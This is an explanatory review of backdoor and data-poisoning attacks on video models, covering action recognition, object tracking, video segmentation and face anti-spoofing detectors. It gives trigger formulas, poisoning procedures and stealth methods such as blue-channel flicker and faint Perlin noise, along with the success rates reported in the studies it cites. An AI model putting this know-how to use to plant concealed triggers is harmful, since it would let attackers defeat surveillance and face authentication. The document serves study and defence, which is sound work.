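# Backdoor triggers spread over time in video recognition and detection models

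## How video models use time and how a backdoor can hide in it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal that an attacker has chosen. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger is often a small patch or a faint overlay. Video models also process change over time, so an attacker can also use a trigger such as a flicker, a pair of swapped frames or the wave of a hand.

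Suppose a shop uses 1,000 short camera clips to train a model to recognize "walking", "carrying a box" and "climbing over the counter". Before training, an attacker takes 50 clips of carrying and climbing, adds a small yellow square to the corner of each, and relabels them "walking". Training adjusts the model to match the labels, and in those 50 clips only the square indicates "walking", so the model learns to answer "walking" whenever the square is there. Anyone who can get the square into the picture can then climb over the counter and be classified as walking.

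This way of planting a backdoor is called data poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that the attacker alters, which is 5% in the example. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the two measures that nearly every study reports, both of which the attacker wants to be high. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, here "walking". It excludes clips that really show walking because they would count as successes even without a backdoor.

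In false-label poisoning, the attacker relabels the altered clips, so anyone who watches them can notice that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only examples of the target class and keeps their correct labels, so the yellow square would go on clips of people who really are walking. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, explain that this is harder because the content of the clip already accounts for its label, so the network can learn the class without relying on the trigger. They report the poisoning rate as a share of the target class rather than of the whole dataset. They usually altered 30% of the class, which in one experiment meant 30 clips beside 71 clean ones, or only 0.3% of the whole dataset.

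Studies also differ in how much control they give the attacker. A data supplier can add altered examples to a training set but takes no part in the training. Zhao and colleagues assume a supplier who knows the model's architecture and has the clean training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, call that access impractical; their supplier does not know the architecture but may add clips with false labels. An outside trainer has far more control. In Hammoud and colleagues' version, the victim hands over the data and the choice of network, and accepts the model if it does well on a private set of test videos. Someone who downloads a trained model from a stranger is in much the same position as this victim. Recent work on other video tasks, such as *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation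 Models* (2025), still uses both kinds of attacker.

Most of the experiments concern action recognition, in which a model names what people in a clip are doing. The UCF-101 dataset has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, and HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. Kinetics is a much larger collection of YouTube clips, and researchers commonly train a network on it before adapting the network to one of the smaller datasets.

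### How models combine frames

A digital video is a sequence of still images, or frames. The simplest way to process it is to run an image network, usually a convolutional neural network (CNN), on each frame. The network turns the frame into a list of numbers, called its features. Video models that work this way differ in how they use these features.

A CNN+LSTM passes the CNN's output for each frame, in order, to a recurrent network (the LSTM, or long short-term memory), which keeps a state and updates it at every frame. How it processes frame 10 therefore depends on frames 1 to 9. Zhao and colleagues trained only the LSTM and kept the CNN fixed, as trained on still photographs. In such a victim model, any sensitivity to frame order must come from the LSTM.

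Three-dimensional convolution merges the two steps. It slides a small filter across the height and width of the image, as an ordinary convolution does, but the filter also spans several neighbouring frames, so it can respond to an edge moving left and ignore the same edge at rest. I3D makes its 3D filters by "inflating" the filters of an image network along the time axis. R(2+1)D splits each 3D filter into a filter over space followed by one over time, which takes less computation. SlowFast runs two 3D networks side by side, one on few frames and one on many. *PIC* (2020) points out that a standard convolution over time learns the exact order of the inputs within its window, and proposes a replacement that does not.

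The temporal shift module (TSM) gets a similar effect from an image network, which needs less computation. It moves part of each frame's features to the frame before and part to the frame after, so the next ordinary convolution works on a mixture of features from neighbouring frames. Transformers such as TimeSformer use attention instead. Each patch of each frame draws information from patches in other frames, weighted by relevance. Attention alone does not account for frame order, so these models add a code for each frame's position.

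Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction the content at each pixel moves from one frame to the next, so the network does not have to compare the frames itself. A two-stream model gives ordinary frames to one network and optical flow to a second, then combines their outputs. Because each flow image is computed from two neighbouring frames, reversing a video changes the flow images themselves as well as their order.

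### Clip sampling

Few of these models receive a whole video. A ten-second recording at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, and clip sampling reduces that to a number the network can handle. Zhao and colleagues gave I3D 64 frames per video and their CNN+LSTM one frame in every five. Hammoud and colleagues used 32 frames. They note that recognition systems tend to take several clips and crops from a video at test time, so a trigger in a single frame may never reach the model, and one in a corner may fall outside the crop. If a model takes 32 evenly spaced frames out of 250, the chance that it samples a one-frame trigger is about one in eight.

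Frame sampling can also change a signal's rhythm. If a video's odd frames are bright and its even frames are dark, a sampler that keeps every fourth frame takes frames 1, 5, 9 and 13, which are all bright, so the flicker disappears. A sampler that keeps every fifth frame takes frames 1, 6, 11 and 16, which still alternate. An attacker must therefore either know how frames are sampled or choose a temporal signal that survives most sampling methods.

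An outside trainer knows how the system samples and crops video. That attacker can prepare a triggered clip of the right length and size, so that sampling and cropping remove nothing, unless the system requires longer videos. A data supplier has to guess how the clips will be processed. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by placing their trigger in 32-frame clips and then reducing the clips to 16 frames before training. The attack success rate was still 96.36%, with clean accuracy of 90.98%. However, reducing a full recording to a short clip removes a much larger share of the frames.

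### What makes a trigger temporal

Write a clip as a list of frames, (x1, x2, …, xL). A static trigger applies one operation to every frame separately:

(x1, …, xL) → (P(x1), …, P(xL)),

where P might paste a yellow square. A frame-varying trigger uses a different operation for each frame, P1(x1), P2(x2) and so on; the square might jump about. Each frame still carries a complete pattern, and a person who looked at one frame could find it.

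A temporal trigger is a function of the whole clip:

(x1, …, xL) → T(x1, …, xL),

with the further condition that one frame of the result does not contain the trigger. Reversal is the plainest case, T(x1, …, xL) = (xL, …, x1). A flicker trigger can take the form xi + a·sin(2πqi/r) for frame i, where a is the strength of the brightness change, q the number of cycles per second and r the frame rate. Any one frame is then a little brighter or darker than it would have been, as it might be if a cloud passed. The rhythm exists only across frames.

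### Why some models cannot respond to order

Whether a network can learn such a trigger depends on how it combines frames. Take a model that scores each frame separately and averages the scores. If g(xi) is the list of class scores for frame i, the output for the clip is

s(x1, …, xL) = [g(x1) + g(x2) + … + g(xL)] / L.

The sum s does not depend on the order of its terms, so reversing the clip, swapping two frames or shuffling all of them leaves s unchanged, whatever function g training has produced. Poisoning cannot change this. If an attacker labels reversed climbing clips "walking" while the originals keep the label "climbing", the model has to fit two labels to the same sum. The attack success rate will equal the rate at which the model already mistakes clean clips from other classes for "walking", and any increase in that rate lowers clean accuracy. The same holds if the model averages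 features instead of scores and classifies the average. A pure timing trigger, which only reorders frames, can therefore work only on a model that compares frames.

The argument does not cover other changes to a video. Freezing the picture repeats a frame and gives it extra weight in the sum. Flicker changes the frames themselves, so an averaging model could in principle detect that a clip contains some unusually bright and dark frames, though not their timing. Other models are partly sensitive to order. *Video BagNet* (2023) describes networks that keep order only within short windows. Such a network could detect that two neighbouring frames were swapped but would hardly detect a swap of the video's first and second halves.

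A model gains little from tracking frame order on the standard datasets. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) compared averaging over frames with a module that kept the order of eight frames. Keeping the order raised accuracy from 82.69% to 83.83% on UCF-101 and lowered it from 63.34% to 63.18% on a 200-class version of Kinetics. Training on shuffled frames made no difference on UCF-101. On Something-Something, a dataset of people handling objects with classes such as moving something down, keeping the order raised accuracy from 19.53% to 34.44%. These networks are old, but the point about the data still holds. High clean accuracy on UCF-101 does not show that a model compares frames, and the backdoor studies of Zhao, Hammoud, Li and their colleagues all rely on that dataset.

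Current video encoders differ considerably in how sensitive they are to the order of frames. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, ran Something-Something clips backwards through four frozen encoders. They scored each encoder by how far its internal representation moved, multiplied by the share of changed predictions that switched to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. Meta's V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting the features of missing parts of a video, scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as Google's VideoPrism. A reversal trigger would presumably be easier to plant in the V-JEPA models, though they did not test this. Among video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text, *Video-HOCA* (2026) found that shuffling 16 frames had little effect on a large Qwen3.5 model's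 results on some tasks but made them clearly worse on one. Giving the model only the middle frame lowered its results more than shuffling did.

A model that can compare frames may still miss a signal that exists only between them. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) used videos in which every frame looks like random noise, and a word or shape appears only because its dots drift one way and the background drifts the other. People named the content about 98% of the time, while every video-language model tested, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. The researchers then trained two vision networks on the easier task of telling whether anything was hidden in the noise. One averaged per-frame features and failed, as the argument above predicts. The other, V-JEPA 2, processes frames jointly, but it also stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When the researchers computed optical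 flow and drew the motion boundaries onto the frames, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from zero to 51.54%. So a simple algorithm can detect a signal between frames that a network misses, even when the network's design should let it detect the signal. Fine noise is a severe test, and a flicker of the whole picture is a much coarser signal. Still, these results mean that each kind of temporal trigger needs to be tested on each kind of model.

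### What "no single frame reveals it" can mean

Papers on temporal triggers often state that no single frame gives them away. The phrase covers three different situations.

Some attacks put a faint piece of the trigger in every frame. Li and colleagues change the frequency content of a whole clip, which spreads a slight disturbance over all its frames. Weak flicker is another example. These attacks change every frame, but too slightly or in too ordinary a way for a person to notice. A more sensitive per-frame detector might therefore find the trigger.

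In other triggers, every frame is unaltered and only the order or timing changes, so inspecting frames one at a time cannot reveal the trigger, however good the detector. *T-Backdoor* (2026) builds such triggers from playback speed, delay and fixed swaps of frames, for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which also used event data, a plain shift in time was consistently the weakest trigger. Comparing frames does not guarantee detection either. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short image sequences and asked five open-weight vision-language models whether anything was out of order. The best model result was 57.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, while people scored between 75% and 91.7%. The same models often spotted a frame replaced by noise, with accuracy of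 up to 99.6%. They had not been trained for the task, whereas poisoned examples train a backdoored model to recognise the change in order or timing that serves as its trigger.

In the remaining attacks, each frame shows an ordinary scene and the trigger is a movement, such as a person scratching their head twice or a car drifting to the left and back. The recording needs no editing. The frame-averaging argument is weaker here than it seems, because a movement also puts the body into certain positions, and a model could learn to recognize a raised hand rather than the act of raising it. To show that the trigger is the movement, an experiment needs clips with the same positions in a different order, such as a hand going down where the trigger is a hand going up.

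## Image patterns placed in video, with false labels and with correct ones

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a video model is to take a trigger that works on still images, such as a coloured square in the corner, and add it to the frames. If this works, an attacker has little reason to use flicker or reordered frames, so image triggers are the baseline for judging temporal ones. How well image triggers work depends heavily on whether the attacker can give the altered clips false labels.

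### Five image triggers with false labels

Hammoud and colleagues took five triggers from image research. BadNet pastes a small patch onto the picture. Blend mixes a second picture faintly into the first. SIG adds stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. WaNet warps the picture slightly. FTrojan changes a middle-frequency and a high-frequency component of the picture, which adds a fine texture that people rarely notice.

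They tested a static and a frame-varying version of each trigger, both covering all 32 frames of a clip. In the second, the patch moves to a new place in every frame, Blend uses fresh random noise, SIG changes the spacing of its stripes, WaNet warps each frame differently, and FTrojan alters a different frequency component. They added the trigger to 10% of the training clips and relabelled those clips as the target class. They then trained I3D networks on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics whose actions can also be recognised by sound. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

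| Trigger | UCF-101, static | UCF-101, frame-varying | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, frame-varying | Kinetics-Sounds, static | Kinetics-Sounds, frame-varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.63 | 99.97 | 98.89 | 99.54 | 99.09 | 99.74 |
| Blend | 99.26 | 99.44 | 86.73 | 95.95 | 97.54 | 95.79 |
| SIG | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.80 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 100.00 |
| WaNet | 99.84 | 99.79 | 99.61 | 99.80 | 99.09 | 99.61 |
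| FTrojan | 99.34 | 99.34 | 97.52 | 98.69 | 97.86 | 95.27 |

All but one of the thirty attack success rates are above 95%. Clean accuracy barely changed, and the largest loss on any dataset was about 2.5 percentage points, for frame-varying Blend on HMDB-51. On UCF-101 the ordinary model scored 93.95%, and no backdoored model scored less. BadNet, SIG and FTrojan also worked on the SlowFast and TSM networks, with success rates between 97.78% and 100% on UCF-101. So did three triggers that imitate ordinary video faults: frame lag, motion blur and compression glitches.

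In fifteen comparisons by Hammoud and colleagues, varying the trigger from frame to frame raised the attack success rate in eleven, usually by less than a percentage point, and lowered clean accuracy in eight. They conclude that it almost always improves both measures, but their results support this only for the success rate. The one large gain, for Blend on HMDB-51, also involved a change of pattern, because the static version blended in a picture and the frame-varying version blended in noise. Since the static triggers already succeeded nearly 100% of the time, these tests could hardly have shown whether the networks used the change between frames.

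A temporal trigger can therefore raise the success rate very little for an attacker who controls the labels and the training, but it may be easier to conceal.

### How many frames need to carry the trigger

A patch in one frame is harder to find than a patch in all 32, but clip sampling may remove that frame. To see how many frames an attacker should alter, Hammoud and colleagues trained models on UCF-101 clips with the trigger in 1, 8, 16 or all 32 frames, or in a random number of them. They tested each model on clips with 1, 8, 16 and 32 triggered frames. The backdoor worked most reliably across these tests in the model trained with one triggered frame per poisoned clip.

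They explain this as training for the worst case, in which only one triggered frame is sampled. A model that has learned to react to one such frame will usually react to thirty-two as well. A model trained with the trigger in every frame can learn a weak response to each frame that adds up over the clip, and the total may be too small when only one frame carries the trigger.

Hammoud and colleagues do not specify which trigger they used in that test, although the choice affects the result. In further experiments, they used the same number of triggered frames in training and testing. With static triggers in a single frame on UCF-101, SIG reached 95.27% and BadNet 92.62%, but WaNet reached only 69.84%, Blend 65.15% and FTrojan 3.52%. FTrojan was still at 3.75% with eight frames, then rose to 95% with sixteen. On Kinetics-Sounds, it reached only 5.95% with sixteen frames but 97.86% with all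 32. Training on one triggered frame is therefore good advice only if the network can learn the trigger from one frame, which it does not do with a trigger as faint as FTrojan.

FTrojan is also the one case where variation between frames made a large difference. With eight triggered frames on UCF-101, the frame-varying version reached 96.33% and the static version 3.75%. With sixteen on Kinetics-Sounds, the figures were 60.49% and 5.95%. The network's temporal filters may have responded to the changes between frames, or some of the frequency components in the frame-varying version may have been easier to learn. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to use the same set of components in both versions, with each clip in the static version limited to one of them.

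The FTrojan results suggest that temporal triggers may fail when a sampler drops half the frames. Many of these triggers are faint in any one frame, so the remaining frames might contain too little of the trigger for the model to learn from or react to.

### Why a correct label makes poisoning harder

All the results so far rely on false labels. In the clean-label version of the shop example, the yellow square appears only on clips of real walking. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the labelled class. The gradient of this loss with respect to that class's score has magnitude 1 − p.

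For a clip of someone climbing over the counter with the false label "walking", p might be 0.01. The push is then 0.99, and only the square supports the label. For a clip of real walking, the gait alone soon raises p to 0.99, so the push drops to 0.01. The model can then lower the loss further without using the square. The gait also appears in every walking clip, while the square appears in only some. The model may still learn the square as a minor sign of walking, but when the attacker uses the backdoor, that sign has to outweigh the sight of a person climbing over a counter.

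Researchers in other fields give much the same account. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of images, describes the trigger as competing with the target class's features. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the same reason for text as Zhao and colleagues give for video. *HalluProbe* (2026), which studies backdoors in vision-language models, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier than false-label ones.

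### An optimized patch and weakened clips

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2020 by strengthening the trigger and weakening the content of the poisoned clips. Their attacker can first use the clean training data and the victim's architecture to train an ordinary copy of the model.

The attacker then designs a patch with the help of this copy. Take clips x1, x2, …, xn from classes other than the target. Let m be a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let t hold the pixel values of the patch. The attacker looks for the t that minimizes

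Σi −log ptarget((1 − m)·xi + m·t),

where ptarget is the probability that the clean model gives to the target class. This is the ordinary training loss with the roles reversed. The network stays fixed, and the pixels of the patch change step by step in whatever direction raises the probability of the target class. Because the same t has to work on all the clips, the result is a patch that pushes almost any video towards the target. Zhao and colleagues call it a universal adversarial trigger. The victim's model then has much less to learn about the patch than about an arbitrary yellow square.

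Next, the attacker picks some clips of the target class and adds a small disturbance to each, limiting how far any pixel can change. The disturbance lowers the clean model's confidence in the correct class, although a person still sees the same action. Because p falls and 1 − p rises, training pushes the model harder to use some other feature to predict the label. The attacker provides that feature by pasting the patch onto these clips, and leaves their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker needs only the patch.

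This method reached an attack success rate of 82.2% on UCF-101 with 30% of the target class altered. An earlier clean-label method for images reached 1.1%, roughly the rate of random guessing among 101 classes. Zhao and colleagues name four conditions under which image methods tend to fail, all of which applied here: inputs with more dimensions, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and correct labels.

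The success rate rose at first with the class poisoning rate and then fell, possibly because the poisoned training clips contain both the disturbance and the patch, while the triggered test clips contain only the patch. If poisoned clips make up most of the class, the model may learn to rely on both together.

When a patch is designed to fool a clean model, some of its success may not come from the poisoning. Testing the triggered clips on a model trained only on clean data can show whether it does. *Temporal Poisoning* ran this control for its clean-label timing triggers, and the clean model almost never chose the target class. The control matters more for an optimized patch than for a timing change, because the patch is designed to cause errors in a clean model.

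A 16 by 16 patch covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 frame, a fraction of 0.0051, or about 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues give the area as 0.005%, about a hundredth of the true figure. They seem to have put a percent sign after the fraction without converting it.

### Why the patch is not a temporal trigger

The optimization can give the patch different pixel values in each frame, so its colours change as the clip plays. This may be why the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the attack as using "universal temporal triggers". But every frame contains a complete, visible patch, so it is a frame-varying trigger.

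Zhao and colleagues also attacked networks that take optical flow as input. The success rate was 68.5% with ordinary colour frames, 15.2% with optical flow and 54.7% with both. The low rate with optical flow suggests that the backdoor depended mostly on the patch's appearance. If it had depended mainly on how the patch changes over time, the attack should have worked well on a network that receives only motion.

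It is not conclusive, because flow algorithms track recognizable details from one frame to the next. A small square whose pixels all change at once gives them little to track, so the flow images may have contained hardly any usable trace of the patch. The result for the combined network is easier to explain, because the flow network responds little to the trigger and its output counts against that of the network that the trigger affects.

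### False and correct labels compared

Zhao and colleagues concluded that image triggers do poorly in video. Hammoud and colleagues present their results as contradicting this, but the two sets of results are compatible because the attackers had very different powers. Hammoud and colleagues used false labels, altered 10% of the whole training set and trained the model themselves. Zhao and colleagues kept the labels correct and in one experiment altered 30 clips, about 0.3% of the set.

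The two studies could not have poisoned equal shares of the training set, because a clean-label attacker can alter only the target class, and a typical class makes up about 1% of UCF-101. Ten per cent of the training set is roughly a thousand clips, about ten times the size of the 101-clip class that Zhao and colleagues poisoned. The studies show that image triggers work in video when the attacker has enough control, but they cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the number of poisoned clips.

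A fairer comparison comes from object tracking, in which a model receives an object's position in the first frame and draws a box around it in later frames. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, tested both kinds of label with the same trackers and datasets. For false labels, they moved the box from the object to the trigger pattern, which taught the tracker to follow the pattern. For correct labels, they laid the pattern over the object, so the tracker learned it as part of the object's appearance. They poisoned either scattered frames from different videos or every frame of the chosen videos.

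One of their attacks was meant to make the tracker draw the box too small. They measured the effect with a ratio that stayed near 1 for a clean tracker and fell as the box shrank. These are the results at the strongest setting, with the SiamFC++ tracker on the GOT10K dataset.

| Poisoned frames | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean tracker) | 1.051 | 1.051 |
| Scattered frames | 0.743 | 1.002 |
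| Whole videos | 0.732 | 0.728 |

Correct labels had almost no effect when the pattern was placed in scattered frames, but worked as well as false ones when it was placed in whole videos. This is likely because trackers of this type learn by matching two frames of the same video. A pattern in scattered frames will usually be present in only one of the two, so it doesn't help the tracker match them, while a pattern in every frame helps reliably.

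The gap between false and correct labels did not close in every test. Gu and colleagues also made the tracker's box drift off course. With a second tracker, SiamRPN++, on the OTB100 dataset, their measure of drift at the strongest setting was 0.288 for false labels and 0.216 for correct ones, even with whole videos poisoned, compared with 0.032 for a clean tracker. How much correct labels weaken the attack thus depends on the model and on how the poisoned frames enter training, and in some set-ups they do not weaken it at all. But action recognition differs from tracking because a tracker has to learn what a particular object looks like from the video itself, so a pattern on the object is useful information, whereas an action class already has plenty of features of its own.

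False labels do not guarantee success either. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* tested image triggers on models such as SAM2, which trace the outline of an object that the user has marked with a point, a box or a rough mask. The attacker wanted the object to vanish from the output when the trigger appeared. The BadNet attack, which trains the model in the usual way on false outlines, succeeded less than 5% of the time. Because the user's mark directs the model to the object, the model's attention stayed there instead of on the trigger. Clean and triggered frames also updated the image encoder in nearly the same direction during training, so it never learned to tell them apart.

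The attack worked once the researchers controlled training and split it into two stages. They first trained the encoder to map every triggered frame to the features of one chosen image, while leaving the features of clean frames unchanged. They then trained only the mask decoder, the part that draws the outline, to output an empty outline for those features. With the Blend trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate on the DAVIS dataset reached 95.3% when the user marked the object with a point. This method requires changing the training procedure, which a data supplier could not have done. The near-perfect scores in action recognition are therefore a poor predictor of attack success in tasks where the user's input already narrows down the answer.

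### Faint noise that changes smoothly

Zhao and colleagues' patch is made of strongly coloured pixels that stand out from the scene. Xie, Yan and Hong (2022), in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, replaced it with Perlin noise, a method that film and game artists use to draw natural-looking textures such as smoke or marble. The method places random directions at the points of a regular grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Here the grid has three dimensions: width, height and time. For a pixel at position (x, y) in frame t, the noise is

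P(x, y, t) = Σk s(x·2^k/λs, y·2^k/λs, t·2^k/λt),

where s is the basic noise function and each further term adds finer detail. The wavelength λs sets the size of the texture's features in the picture, and λt sets how slowly they change over time. A last step turns P into K·sin(2πφP), where φ controls the look of the texture and K limits its strength, usually to between 8 and 12 of the 255 brightness levels. The result is a faint patch, 20 or 30 pixels wide in a frame of 320 by 240, that shifts gradually from one frame to the next.

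The paper's formula for applying the patch replaces the original pixels with the noise. Noise values this low would leave a nearly black square, so Xie and colleagues presumably added the noise to the original pixels instead. That would also fit their survey, in which 49 students compared pairs of videos. The students saw a difference in 6 of 244 pairs when one video carried the noise patch, in 8 of 246 when the two videos were identical, and in 157 of 246 with Zhao and colleagues' patch.

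The noise patch remains a frame-varying trigger, since each frame contains a complete piece of texture. Xie and colleagues varied its size, strength and position, but none of these changes affected the success rate much. They compared it with a static patch of random pixels but not with a static version of the same noise, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the texture's movement.

Their way of poisoning is unusual in that the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker starts with a clip v′ from some other class, say brushing teeth, with the noise patch on it. The attacker then takes several clips of the target class, say applying eye make-up, and changes them slightly into v1, v2, …, vN so as to minimize

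‖Σi wi·F(vi) − F(v′)‖²,

where F(v) is the list of features that a trained network computes for clip v. The weights wi are positive and add up to 1, and no pixel may move more than 8 levels from its original value. In words, the features of the triggered clip should be a weighted average of the features of the poisoned clips. To make the attack work on videos that the attacker has not seen, Xie and colleagues repeat this over many triggered clips from the source class.

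The method relies on the victim's model ending in a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. If every poisoned clip scores higher for "applying eye make-up" than for "brushing teeth", any weighted average of their features does too. Once the victim has trained the classifier to label the poisoned clips correctly, it will give the triggered clip the same label.

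This holds only while F stays the same. Xie and colleagues assume that the victim downloads a network trained on Kinetics, freezes it as a feature extractor and trains only the last part on the new data, which is a common way to save computation. A victim who retrains the whole network changes F, and the features of the triggered clip may drift away from those of the poisoned clips.

The attack did well under the frozen-feature assumption. With 30% of the target class poisoned, I3D on UCF-101 classified 89.5% to 96.5% of triggered clips as the target, depending on their original class. With 20% poisoned, success rates for nine pairs of classes ranged from 86.7% to 93.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.3%. When the attacker prepared the clips on one network and the victim used another, the success rate on UCF-101 dropped to about 50%. These figures are for attacks from one chosen class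 to another, which are easier than the usual attack, where a single trigger has to work on clips from every other class.

The comparison with the older patch is also weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues list ten success rates for Zhao and colleagues' method, one for each class that the triggered clips came from, and all ten are lower than their own. But Zhao and colleagues had published nine of those ten rates for different target classes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable and the size of the improvement is unknown.

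### Clean-label poisoning in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on images has removed some of these limits. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) prepared poisoned pictures that work whether the victim freezes the feature network or retrains all of it. They used physical objects as triggers and tested the attacks on face recognition and animal classification. Their clean-label attacks did better than false-label ones in the hardest cases, where the backdoor had to work under real-world conditions that differed from the training pictures. Evidently, using correct labels doesn't always put an attacker at a disadvantage if the attacker can optimize the poisoned examples.

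*Checkerboard* computes its trigger from a formula instead of optimizing it, so the attacker needs neither a copy of the model nor the victim's data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, 20 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of up to 95.72%. Those images made up 0.4% of the target class, whereas Zhao and colleagues usually altered 30%. But CIFAR-10 has low resolution and only ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures in each. Zhao and colleagues blamed four conditions for the failure of image methods in video, and only one of them, correct labels, was present in this test. A similar formula for video would also have to work under the other three.

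Recent work on video has moved away from action recognition. Gu and colleagues attacked object tracking, as did *TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned the trackers' training data without touching the training process. *TSBA* optimized its triggers, as Zhao and colleagues had, and placed them on both the object and a chosen part of the background. The attack also degraded trackers that use information from earlier frames. For action recognition, the 2025 survey's example of a clean-label attack is still the patch from 2020.

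## Flicker in brightness and colour

Unlike the triggers described so far, flicker in the brightness or colour of whole frames never puts the complete pattern into a single frame. Two related attacks, from 2019 and 2022, use flicker to target face authentication instead of action recognition.

Someone can try to fool a door or phone that unlocks for a face by playing a video of the owner in front of the camera. To guard against this, a network called a rebroadcast detector classifies the incoming video as live or replayed, using signs such as blinking, facial expressions and head movements. If it classifies the video as live, a second network identifies the face. The attacker wants the detector to accept replayed videos that contain the trigger, so the target class is "live". The trigger must also leave the face recognizable so that the second network can still identify it as the owner's.

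### A sine wave in brightness

Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, made the brightness of the video rise and fall as a sine wave. They multiplied every pixel of frame j by

(1 − D) + D·sin(2πqj/r),

where D is the strength of the trigger, q the number of cycles per second and r the frame rate. The factor moves between 1 − 2D and 1, so the trigger only ever darkens the picture. With D = 0.1, brightness swings between 80% and 100% of its original level.

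The idea came from video watermarking, where slow changes in average brightness can survive being filmed from a screen. A trigger in a replayed video must survive the same process, because the authentication camera films the attacker's screen. Every pixel in a frame changes by the same factor, so tilting or cropping the picture does not remove the signal. In simulations, rotating the picture by up to 15 degrees or rescaling it by up to 20% did not affect the success rate. Gamma correction, which adjusts brightness nonlinearly as cameras and screens do, lowered the rate slightly, and white balancing raised it slightly.

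The detector was a small network that took 12 frames covering one second of video. It applied 3D convolutions to groups of three frames and passed the results to an LSTM. Bhalerao and colleagues trained it on Replay-Attack, a dataset of 1,300 clips of 50 people. Without a backdoor, it misclassified 1.2% of live sequences and 3.5% of replayed ones.

The tests mainly used false-label poisoning, in which flicker was added to replayed videos and the videos were relabelled "live". Altering as little as 3% of the training data was enough for the attack to work, especially when the flicker was stronger at test time. With 20% of the data altered and D = 0.2, the attack success rate was 100% from 4 to 6 cycles per second, the fastest flicker that 12 frames per second can carry. The network therefore learned fast flicker best, although the watermarking idea behind the attack relied on slow changes.

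Strong flicker also fooled a detector trained only on clean data, so some of the attack's success at high strengths was not due to poisoning. Bhalerao and colleagues attributed the clean detector's errors to distortion of the picture.

The attack was much weaker with correct labels. Its best success rate was just over 50%, which required altering half of the live class, with D = 0.05 in training and 0.15 at test time. Raising the frequency or the training strength had helped with false labels but did not help with correct ones.

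### Flicker in the blue channel

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, aimed to design a flicker trigger that works with correct labels. They assume that the attacker supplies the data and can alter only live videos. The buyer inspects the data before training, so false labels or visible flicker would reveal the attack.

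A digital video stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. Guo and colleagues left red and green alone and multiplied the blue values of frame j by

(1 − D) + D·cos(2π(j − 1)/T),

where T is the length of one cycle in frames. In their experiments T was 2, so the cosine alternated between 1 and −1 and the factor between 1 and 1 − 2D. For D = 0.07 the factor alternates between 1 and 0.86. If the average blue value in the scene is 120, successive frames have averages of about 120, 103, 120, 103 and so on. For D = 0.3 the factor alternates between 1 and 0.4, and the averages are 120, 48, 120, 48. At 25 frames per second, either version completes 12.5 cycles per second.

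They chose blue because the human eye is least sensitive to it and most sensitive to yellowish green. In the standard formula for high-definition television, blue contributes about 7% of a pixel's brightness and green about 72%. Cutting the blue value of a grey pixel by 14% therefore lowers its brightness by about 1%, while the same cut in all three colours lowers it by 14%. A network receives the three colours as three grids of numbers with no such built-in weighting, so it can detect a 14% change in one grid as easily as in another.

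The short cycle also helps hide the trigger, because flicker is harder to see at T = 2 than at T = 8. Guo and colleagues describe the trigger as imperceptible at D = 0.07 and hardly noticeable below 0.1. That is their own judgement, whereas Xie and colleagues asked students to compare pairs of videos. But a plot of average blue against time would show the alternation immediately.

The same preference for blue appears in recent work on images. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the Blend trigger from its usual 20% in every colour to 20% in red, 10% in green and 30% in blue.

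This trigger may not be purely temporal, because the formula also lowers a clip's average blue. Over a full cycle the factor averages 1 − D, so a clip has 7% less blue overall when D = 0.07 and 30% less when D = 0.3. A model that only averaged its frames could detect this yellowish tint without detecting any rhythm. One could test for this by showing the backdoored model a video with blue reduced by the same 7% or 30% in every frame. Guo and colleagues activated the backdoor only with the flicker, so their results do not show whether the model responds to the tint or the rhythm. The 2019 experiments offer some indirect evidence for rhythm. Above one cycle per second, faster flicker gave higher success rates, although it darkens a clip by roughly the same average amount as slower flicker.

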